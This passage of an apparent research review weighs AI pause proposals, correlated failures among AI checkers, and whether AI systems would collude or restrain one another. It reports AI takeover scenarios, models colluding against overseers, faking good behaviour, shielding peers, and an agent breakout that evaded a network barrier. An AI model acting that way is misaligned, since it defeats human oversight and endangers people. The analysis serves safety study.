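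China would have reason to agree because it shares many American worries about AI and is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. Both countries would then raise a common limit on capability until the mid-2030s, when they would pause at about the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of AIs at that level would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. At this stage, safety would depend more on containing the AIs than on trusting them. OpenAI's breakout in July 2026 shows how much better containment would have to get, although the plan would use far stricter security than any company does now.

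In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a catastrophe at about 15 percent even under Plan A, though he still thinks the plan is better than any alternative. The authors give the plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### An international halt

Scher and colleagues would stop earlier. They argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue human goals, and that companies are not on track to learn how before they build one. They write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or other dangerous industries, so they think the only acceptable course is to postpone superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which could take decades.

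A halt by only some countries would not last. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. They want the two powers to lead a coalition that offers other countries security and access to AI, and pressures those that refuse to join, with sanctions if necessary.

The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations, but people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than sixteen H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, or the equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The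 agreement would also restrict research towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers achieve more with the permitted compute.

MIRI's earlier *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments should build the ability to halt AI development even if they disagree about whether to use it. It calls the necessary laws, monitoring and institutions an "Off Switch". It rates the risks of loss of control, misuse and war under a halt as low, but says a halt would be hard to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy".

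The two proposals differ mainly on whether people can safely use advanced AI to solve alignment. MIRI would stop development before AI can automate AI research. Kokotajlo suspects that human researchers working alone would not solve alignment even in ten years, and that expert-level AIs might do it in a few, if people can first make those AIs trustworthy. If he is right about human researchers, MIRI's halt would have to be very long. Even so, one of Plan A's authors, replying to readers of the announcement, called a full shutdown a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

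### Can anyone verify a pause?

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A still requires each country to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Inspections also give each side a chance to spy on the other. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many of the systems it needs do not yet exist.

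Supporters reply that the missing technology could be ready soon. Astral Codex Ten says it would take one or two years to develop, and AI Futures Project expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion. Governments could also begin with cruder measures. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant monitoring is ready, and AI Futures Project says countries that had not prepared might have to switch off most of their AI chips temporarily.

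A complete halt is easier to check than a slowdown. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, says governments could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research with declarations and physical inspections, without seeing what runs on each other's computers. To enforce a slowdown, they would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training. The objection is therefore stronger against Plan A than against MIRI's halt, and it is a good reason to develop verification before anyone needs it.

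### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5 percent of chips. It calculates that if China hid that many, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason Plan A opposes a deal that lasts much longer than a decade or two.

Better algorithms would shorten the ten years. The Transparency Plan roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if companies published their research, compared with 14 percent if researchers and inspectors had to stay inside sealed data centres. A reader of the announcement worried that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for sharing such ideas. Plan A limits algorithmic progress but favours keeping research public, so that outsiders can find mistakes in companies' safety arguments.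 It considers bad regulation a bigger danger than secret projects. Nobody knows whether superintelligence can be built with little computing power, but if it can, publishing the method could be disastrous.

Known chips may be a bigger problem than hidden ones. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 in the scenario, and another hundredfold by 2040. By AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could be over in two weeks. In 2040 it might take less than a day. Governments might have only hours to respond, compared with the months they have after a breakout in Gan's example.

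Plan A proposes deterring cheating through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since its own data centres would be destroyed too, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models elsewhere. As in Gan's game, the threat doesn't work as a deterrent if the country making it would be worse off carrying it out than waiting.

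Forethought leans towards limiting chip production first and letting software improve slowly. This is risky because software leaks more easily and may lead to AI whose reasoning people cannot read. But governments can add chips later much more easily than they can persuade companies to destroy them, so limiting chips first seems the better way to begin a long pause. It would also slow Gan's clock, which depends on growing compute.

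### Pauses that never end

Some people fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium and went on to phase out nuclear power. An AI pause could be even harder to lift if governments demanded proof of safety, because nobody can yet prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. Chips would also build up during the pause, making a restart more frightening every year. As long as the pause lasted, people would go without the cures and wealth that advanced AI might bring.

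The biologists' moratorium of 1974 and the American funding pause of 2014 both ended, so a pause will not inevitably be extended. Plan A's supporters worry more that a pause would end too soon. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A pause with no plan for using the time would probably collapse before the problem was solved.

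But this reply doesn't guarantee that the pause would end. Kokotajlo would let it continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and MIRI accepts that its halt might last decades. For people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, an open-ended pause is the purpose of the policy. Others need to know who could end the pause and on what evidence. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing monitoring and deterrence in detail but including almost nothing on how the two governments would make decisions. Setting a date for the pause to lapse unless both sides renewed it would reduce the danger of a permanent ban, but it would also make it easy for a country that wanted to race to leave.

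### The power needed to enforce a pause

Critics also argue that a long pause would need something like a global police state. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander replies that the actual restrictions would mostly mean inspections, paperwork, security standards and higher costs for a few powerful companies, and that nobody would have to monitor ordinary laptops.

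That is a good answer while dangerous training needs a large data centre. However, the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. At that rate, the $500,000 worth of chips that MIRI would allow outside monitored facilities would cost between about $16,000 and $50,000 after ten years. Many more people could then afford clusters above the limit, and better algorithms would make smaller clusters more dangerous. Alexander accepts that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement can work without trust, and that keeping hardware from reaching that point might take measures that look authoritarian. Plan A is meant to finish before then, but a halt of several decades might continue past that point.

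Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, though they think this risk is smaller than the one on the current path. Enforcement could also cause conflict, because a coalition determined to suppress AI everywhere might have to confront a country that refuses to join.

Plan A would bring China close to the United States in compute and algorithms, so if the deal broke down, China would be much better placed to win the race that followed. Forethought fears that this could end in a single global dictatorship, but thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese domination.

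## How many systems must fail, and whether they fail together

An agreement such as Plan A would leave several countries and companies near the frontier. Whether having more AI systems makes catastrophe less likely depends first on how many of them have to fail to cause one. If a dangerous plan succeeds only when every checker misses it, each extra checker helps at least a little. But each extra system adds another chance of catastrophe if a single system out of control is enough to cause it.

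### When every check has to fail

Suppose three AI systems inspect all the code that another AI writes, and any of them can stop the code from running. Each misses 10 percent of the dangerous cases. If they miss cases independently, all three miss only 0.1 percent of the dangerous cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Dung and Mai (2025) do the same calculation in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for ten safety techniques that each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, so using all ten is much safer than using a single technique that fails 1 percent of the time. But if the ten always fail together, the chance that all of them fail is still 10 percent.

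Real checkers are usually somewhere in between. Shared failure means several systems fail on the same case for the same reason. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous cases, and 30 percent of each one's misses have a cause common to all of them, such as a trick that none of them learned to recognise. Together they miss about 3 percent of dangerous cases, thirty times as many as independent checkers would. Adding checkers soon stops helping. Two miss 3.5 percent, three miss 3.04 percent, and a hundred still miss 3 percent.

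### When one failure is enough

Now suppose that each system has a 1 percent chance of going irreversibly out of control. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. With a hundred, it is about 63 percent. If the hundred systems are instead exact copies, so that either all of them go out of control or none do, the chance is still 1 percent. Diversity therefore increases the risk in this case.

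For two systems, A and B, the trade-off is exact:

P(A or B fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

If two systems each have a fixed chance of failing, more overlap between their failures raises the chance that both fail and lowers the chance that at least one fails by the same amount.

Many dangers lie between these extremes, because people or other systems can cope with one failure but not with several at once. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when each system has a 1 percent chance of failing.

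| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Ten independent systems | A hundred independent systems | Any number of systems that always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 26% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 8% | 1% |
| 4 | under 0.001% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 1% |

Ten independent systems are safer than ten copies if a catastrophe requires at least two failures, but with a hundred systems the threshold rises to five. The average number of failures among a hundred systems is one in either case, but independent systems tend to fail one or two at a time, while copies all fail at once, leaving none to respond.

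Misuse often requires only one system to fail, because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Whether one failure is enough for takeover depends on whether the other systems can stop the one that goes wrong. *"Redundant" AI alignment*, an undated blog post, models this with a group of AIs that differ in capability. If the group's defence against a rogue AI is only as strong as its strongest remaining member, nothing can stop the most capable AI. In that case, adding AIs doesn't reduce the risk, and it increases the risk if more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong. If the others can combine their strength perfectly, the risk usually shrinks towards zero as the number of AIs grows.

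The post also simulates cases in between, with an average 5 percent chance that an AI goes wrong. While the AIs' capabilities are still fairly close, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15 percent with ten AIs and 1 percent with 200. Once a few AIs have become far more capable than the rest, the chance could easily exceed 10 percent even with 200. The model assumes that each AI goes wrong independently. If they all had the same fault, there might be no reliable AIs left to stop them.

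Relying on a single system is therefore not always more dangerous than relying on several. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophical paper about decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, similarly warns against condemning the use of one algorithm merely because planting one crop can lead to total crop failure.

### The unilateralist's curse

A single failure can also be a well-meaning person's mistake. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on personal judgment alone, the group takes such steps more often than it should. The member who acts is the one who rates the step most highly, and that member is likely to be overrating it.

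Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do great harm if released, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If each decides alone, the chance that at least one releases its model is 65 percent. If a release requires six of the ten to agree, the chance falls to about one in 7,000. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations.

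The vote works so well only because the developers make independent mistakes. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety test, they are all wrong at the same time in 10 percent of cases. The chance of release is then 10 percent with or without a vote, so the curse is weaker but voting no longer reduces the risk.

Giving every developer a veto has the opposite drawback. If each of the ten has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial release, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will block it.

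### Programs written apart

Engineers relied on programs failing independently long before AI could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the majority output wins. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

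The programs were very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict, and twice eight failed together. Where the students studied didn't explain the shared failures, because programs from both universities had the same faults. Four students, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used.

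Knight and Leveson tested only one short program, and they concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that they never work. Still, their result gives some reason to doubt that rival AI companies will make different mistakes, because the students made many of the same mistakes even though they had agreed not to discuss the project.

Coincidences like these don't require any contact, because some cases are harder than others for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older model of this effect to AI systems that write and check code. Let b be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given case, and t the chance that the tester misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

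P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the cases that are hard for the builder tend to be hard for the tester too. Only if it is zero can engineers simply multiply the two failure rates.

Three checkers can all miss the same case more often than their overall miss rates suggest if they find the same cases hard. Suppose each misses 55 percent of the hardest tenth of cases and 5 percent of the rest, which makes 10 percent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, all three miss 1.7 percent of cases, about 17 times the 0.1 percent found by multiplying their overall miss rates.

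### How similar AI models' mistakes are

AI models have more in common than those students' programs did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models tested on another set of questions, mostly with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. When both were wrong, two models were more likely to agree if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to agree, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

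These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong, so they don't measure how often that happens. They matter most when models vote or when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark a wrong answer as right, and Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated weaker models for this reason. They also simulated a job market in which each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms' choices had been independent.

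Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how far models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. In the simplest version, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91 percent, the score is 0.5, because 91 is halfway from 82 to 100. The paper's score also counts whether the models give the same wrong answer and how much probability they assign to it. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher scores.

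This trend is a problem for plans to have AI check AI, because people will depend on such checks most when models are too capable for people to check. In the same study, nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. But the trend comes from multiple-choice tests of models now well out of date, and it may not hold for open-ended work.

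Comparing models two at a time can understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on two sets of questions and found that all 15 were wrong on about 3 percent of the questions in each set. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only 0.1 percent for one set and 0.5 percent for the other. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company's family. The counts are small, 16 questions out of 480 and 6 out of 200, and some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. But a developer who multiplied the models' failure rates, or even allowed for pairwise correlation, would have expected far fewer shared failures.

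Voting among models gives mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

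That seems too strong. The weakest model got only 57.7 percent right, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. Even so, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of about 75 percent. Someone who doesn't know which models are best could reasonably prefer the vote. Shared errors still lower the vote's accuracy a lot. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

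For safety, a majority vote may be the wrong rule. If any one model can raise an alarm, a group like this one would miss only the 1.6 percent of cases that all 15 get wrong. The drawback is false alarms. On 67 percent of the law questions, some models were right and others wrong, so people would have to investigate most cases.

In forecasting, the correlations look higher still, but they are hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

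Forecasters with nothing in common could get a similar figure, because the same outcome enters both of their errors. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. If two people make up forecasts at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, that adds a variance of only 0.04 to each one's errors, and the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. All three models also overestimated how likely the events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. A government that asked all three about the chance of an attack might well get three exaggerated answers and take their agreement as confirmation.

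Some models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of eight models on 62 tasks, but a correlation of 0.12 between those of Claude and Gemini. In the forecasting study, the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Developers therefore can't assume that two models that fail separately on one kind of task will also fail separately on another.

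None of these studies measures the failures that people fear most. The questions were not designed to defeat the models, but a misaligned AI trying to get past three checkers would look for a case that all three miss, and one might be enough. A joint miss rate of 3 percent on ordinary cases could give little protection against it. Wrong answers about law are also weak evidence of whether models have the same bad aims. OpenAI's July breakout is more direct evidence, though it is only one incident. It involved hundreds of agents, and few of them refused to take part (Tieman and Markou, 2026, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*).

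### Where shared mistakes come from

Training data is probably the hardest common cause to avoid, because competing companies train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem also lists other common causes, noting that two models may descend from the same base model, go through similar safety training, or run with the same tools and instructions. Buying the second model from a different company removes only some of these overlaps.

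A model trained on another model's outputs, a process called distillation, may pick up that model's weaknesses along with its skills. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that attackers could then exploit the same defect in every model distilled from a popular one.

Even models with different training can fail together if they receive the same misleading information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets with AI traders. When the information was deliberately misleading, the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. Using more models from more companies did not address the main cause.

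People may share some of the models' biases. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts tended to be too high or too low on the same topics as those of Spiro's three models, which suggests that the models learned the pattern from human writing. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only five topics, but it is a reason not to assume that a human reviewer will catch whatever a model misses.

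The effect of a model's family is less clear. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that interpret images and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. It estimated that the 17 models had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate quantities and found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Their errors had a correlation of 0.83, or roughly 0.6 to 0.7 after the researchers limited the effect of extreme values.

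Goel and colleagues also investigated why better models make more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture didn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

If the number of companies is a poor guide to independence, developers might do better to measure diversity directly. Tieman and Markou tried this in September 2026. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to compare them, since texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they also compressed scrambled versions of the texts. They then checked whether models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated benchmarks.

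They did, but the link was modest. The average correlation was −0.216, where −1 would be a perfect prediction, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Models whose responses differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors once the researchers held the new measure fixed. The researchers also formed groups of five models and chose the most diverse. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. But the number of questions that all five models got wrong fell by only about 0.4 per 100.

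A company already choosing among several models could use this improvement, but the models' failures would still be far from independent. Tieman and Markou suspect that the models offer little diversity to exploit, because companies' data, architectures and training methods have converged. A developer may therefore have to build a system differently, not just choose better among those on the market.

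### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers can also use several techniques to make one system safe, so that if one fails another may still work. Whether another does still work depends on what makes each technique fail. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Three of them train a model on, respectively, human ratings, another AI's ratings, and a weaker model's judgments. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that goes with traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined results.

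The table gives their judgments for the first six. "May fail" means that the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure.

| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings or a weaker model's judgments | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much extra cost or lower performance | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
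| Models learn to fake good behaviour early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| AIs collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes bad behaviour in general | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |

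The three techniques that train on ratings or judgments are cheap and fit easily into current methods, but they share almost all their weaknesses, so Dung and Mai think relying on them alone is very risky. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but both would be expensive or produce less capable systems, which companies in a race are unlikely to accept.

Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair, because only one condition in the table threatens both. But the table lists each condition separately, and several could hold at once. If models both hide their aims and collude, collusion could defeat debate while deception defeats representation engineering. Two techniques with different weaknesses therefore offer good protection when one condition holds, but may not when two hold together.

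These judgments also concern techniques that developers have barely tried on frontier models, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness might still fail on different occasions. Even so, Dung and Mai have a good argument for funding unusual approaches. A technique that often fails but works when the standard ones don't can add more than a more reliable technique that fails when they do.

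### What partial independence can still do

Several checks are better than one, even if they sometimes fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program good enough to test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. One common mistake was to draw the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be different.

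The researchers then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. A vote can't correct a fault that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. But 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs.

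*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) also found that combining AI-written programs can make software more reliable. The gain depended on the specification, the programming language and how the researchers generated the programs.

Two systems can be more useful if a disagreement triggers a safe stop. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 wing-flap control system that ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red to stop trains when its two programs disagreed. Such a system fails dangerously only when both programs make the same mistake. In the four-option test by Kim and colleagues, comparing the two models' answers would expose every question that only one model got wrong, and the 40 percent of joint errors in which they chose different wrong options. The method works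 only if stopping is safe, which it may not be for an AI system that is defending a network from attack.

Checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment may add more protection than another model would, because a prompt that fools every reviewing model won't necessarily open a blocked network connection. Ghanem suggests mathematical proofs and analysis programs that follow fixed rules, which can restore independence between checks for the kinds of fault they cover. Checks that don't use a model can also fail. A proof that a program meets its specification doesn't help if the specification is wrong, and in September 2026 OpenAI's models got around a network barrier through a flaw in DNS.

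In the example of checkers that share 30 percent of their misses, two together miss 3.5 percent of dangerous cases, and adding a third checker of the same kind lowers that only to 3.04 percent. Adding instead a much worse checker, one that misses 30 percent of dangerous cases but independently of the other two, would lower it to about 1 percent.

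## Whether AI systems would restrain one another or act together

AI systems meant to check one another can let a danger through by accident, because they share a blind spot, or on purpose, because they are colluding against the people who rely on them. Adding a different kind of checker helps with shared blind spots, but does little against collusion if the new checker also benefits from keeping quiet. The hope that many powerful AIs would prevent a takeover therefore depends both on their mistakes being independent and on some of them exposing or resisting any AI that turns on people.

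*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI systems would restrain one another. If two AIs can achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, doing so is rational for both, even if nobody programmed them to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) says AI systems may learn that colluding is advantageous, even if their developers didn't intend them to collude. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that models have sometimes shielded other models in tests.

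### Drexler's conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He has in mind systems that answer questions, including questions about how to make AI safe. Any one of them might try to deceive people. But if several different systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, he thinks people can trust the combined result without trusting any single system.

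On this account, collusion gets harder as the number of systems grows and as they differ more in their abilities, knowledge, situations and roles. The table lists his conditions. The one about communication comes from a later version of the argument.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| The plan works even when some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plan |
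| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ, and some have goals opposed to others' |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information passes only through a few limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that the others can see | They make one-off decisions that the others mostly can't see |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their strategic situation |

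Drexler says the right-hand column is also good engineering. A developer who wants reliable answers would consult several different systems anyway, and would train some of them to find faults in the others' work. These critics succeed when they expose bad answers, so they have an incentive not to collude with the other systems. The developer could also use fixed models that keep no memory between questions, and give each one only the information its task requires.

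His restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), applies the idea to large projects, dividing the work so that no single AI has to run the whole project. Competing models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the steps within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the work and report to people.

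The condition about one-off decisions matters because, as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out, collusion can be an equilibrium in repeated games, meaning that no party gains by abandoning it alone. Collusion can also be tacit, as when firms keep prices high by watching and matching each other without exchanging messages.

Suppose two AIs review each other's work. In each round, both earn 3 if they overlook each other's faults and 1 if both report them. If only one reports, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, reporting always pays better. But suppose there is a chance d of another round after each one, and that after the first report both AIs report in every later round. Overlooking faults then earns 3/(1 − d) in total, and reporting at once earns 5 + d/(1 − d). Collusion pays if

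3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which is true whenever d is at least one half. A model with no memory of earlier rounds can't retaliate, so the threat that holds the collusion together disappears.

Many companies now use AI in ways closer to the left-hand column. They run teams of agents, often on the same model, that keep records and pass messages during long tasks. OpenAI's July breakout suggests that running many agents this way doesn't provide the benefits of Drexler's design. Memory and communication also make agents more useful, so developers would probably give up more by following his conditions today than with the question-answering systems he had in mind.

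### Yudkowsky's reply

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a balance of power among superintelligent AIs would not protect people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes one of his concerns, that equally powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate so well that they would in effect be a single AI.

In a 2022 exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. People might have set up incentives to stop them from cooperating, but he argued that the systems would look for a way around those incentives and would be better at finding one than people were at blocking it. Even systems with different goals could all gain by taking the world from people and dividing it up, unless their goals were exact opposites.

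Yudkowsky thought the AIs would leave people out of the bargain because people couldn't predict them well enough. Each AI could model how the others reason to work out whether they would keep an agreement. An AI would have little reason to keep a promise to people, who couldn't tell whether it would. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

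Drexler's case is meant to hold even for highly capable systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* he assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AIs can infer a great deal about the world from very little information, guess that others like them exist, and are disposed to collude. He replies that such systems would also infer that there are AIs unlike them, some working as judges or competitors, and would recognise that a joint deception was risky or infeasible. To prepare for stronger systems arriving later, he would use the first ones to design defences and test them in simulated attacks. Defenders could then build the successful designs before any attacker arrived, using far more physical resources than an attacker could assemble.

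He also stresses that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing one that fails doesn't refute him. Anyone who dismisses the whole approach has to show that collusion would happen under nearly all arrangements, and nobody has done so. This logic is right, but developers need to know whether their own arrangement prevents collusion. If superintelligent systems colluded successfully, their answers might look just like honest agreement.

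In response to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checks need not rely on the AIs' incentives. Developers can keep adjusting a system through training until it raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. Yudkowsky's conclusion then requires both that the AIs would cooperate and that training for behaviour people can verify would not produce working checks. Christiano also doubts that AIs will soon cooperate by reading each other's code. He expects the early systems to be too messy for this, so they will have to learn about each other mainly from behaviour, as people do.

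Training can only select for objections that people recognise as good. Christiano thinks this can work because checking an answer is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. His argument seems convincing for code or an experimental design, which people can test soon afterwards. It seems less convincing for a plot that would leave no evidence until it succeeded, because developers would have few real examples to train on.

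### Buterin's case for defence

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025, the United States races China, and a misaligned AI wins the trust of its developer and the US government. The AI joins forces with its Chinese counterpart and, in 2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected that in this ending the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Kokotajlo (2025) republished Buterin's essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

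In the scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. He guesses that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, about enough to stop measles, which spreads from one person to roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Multiplying the factors assumes that each measure works just as well alongside the others.

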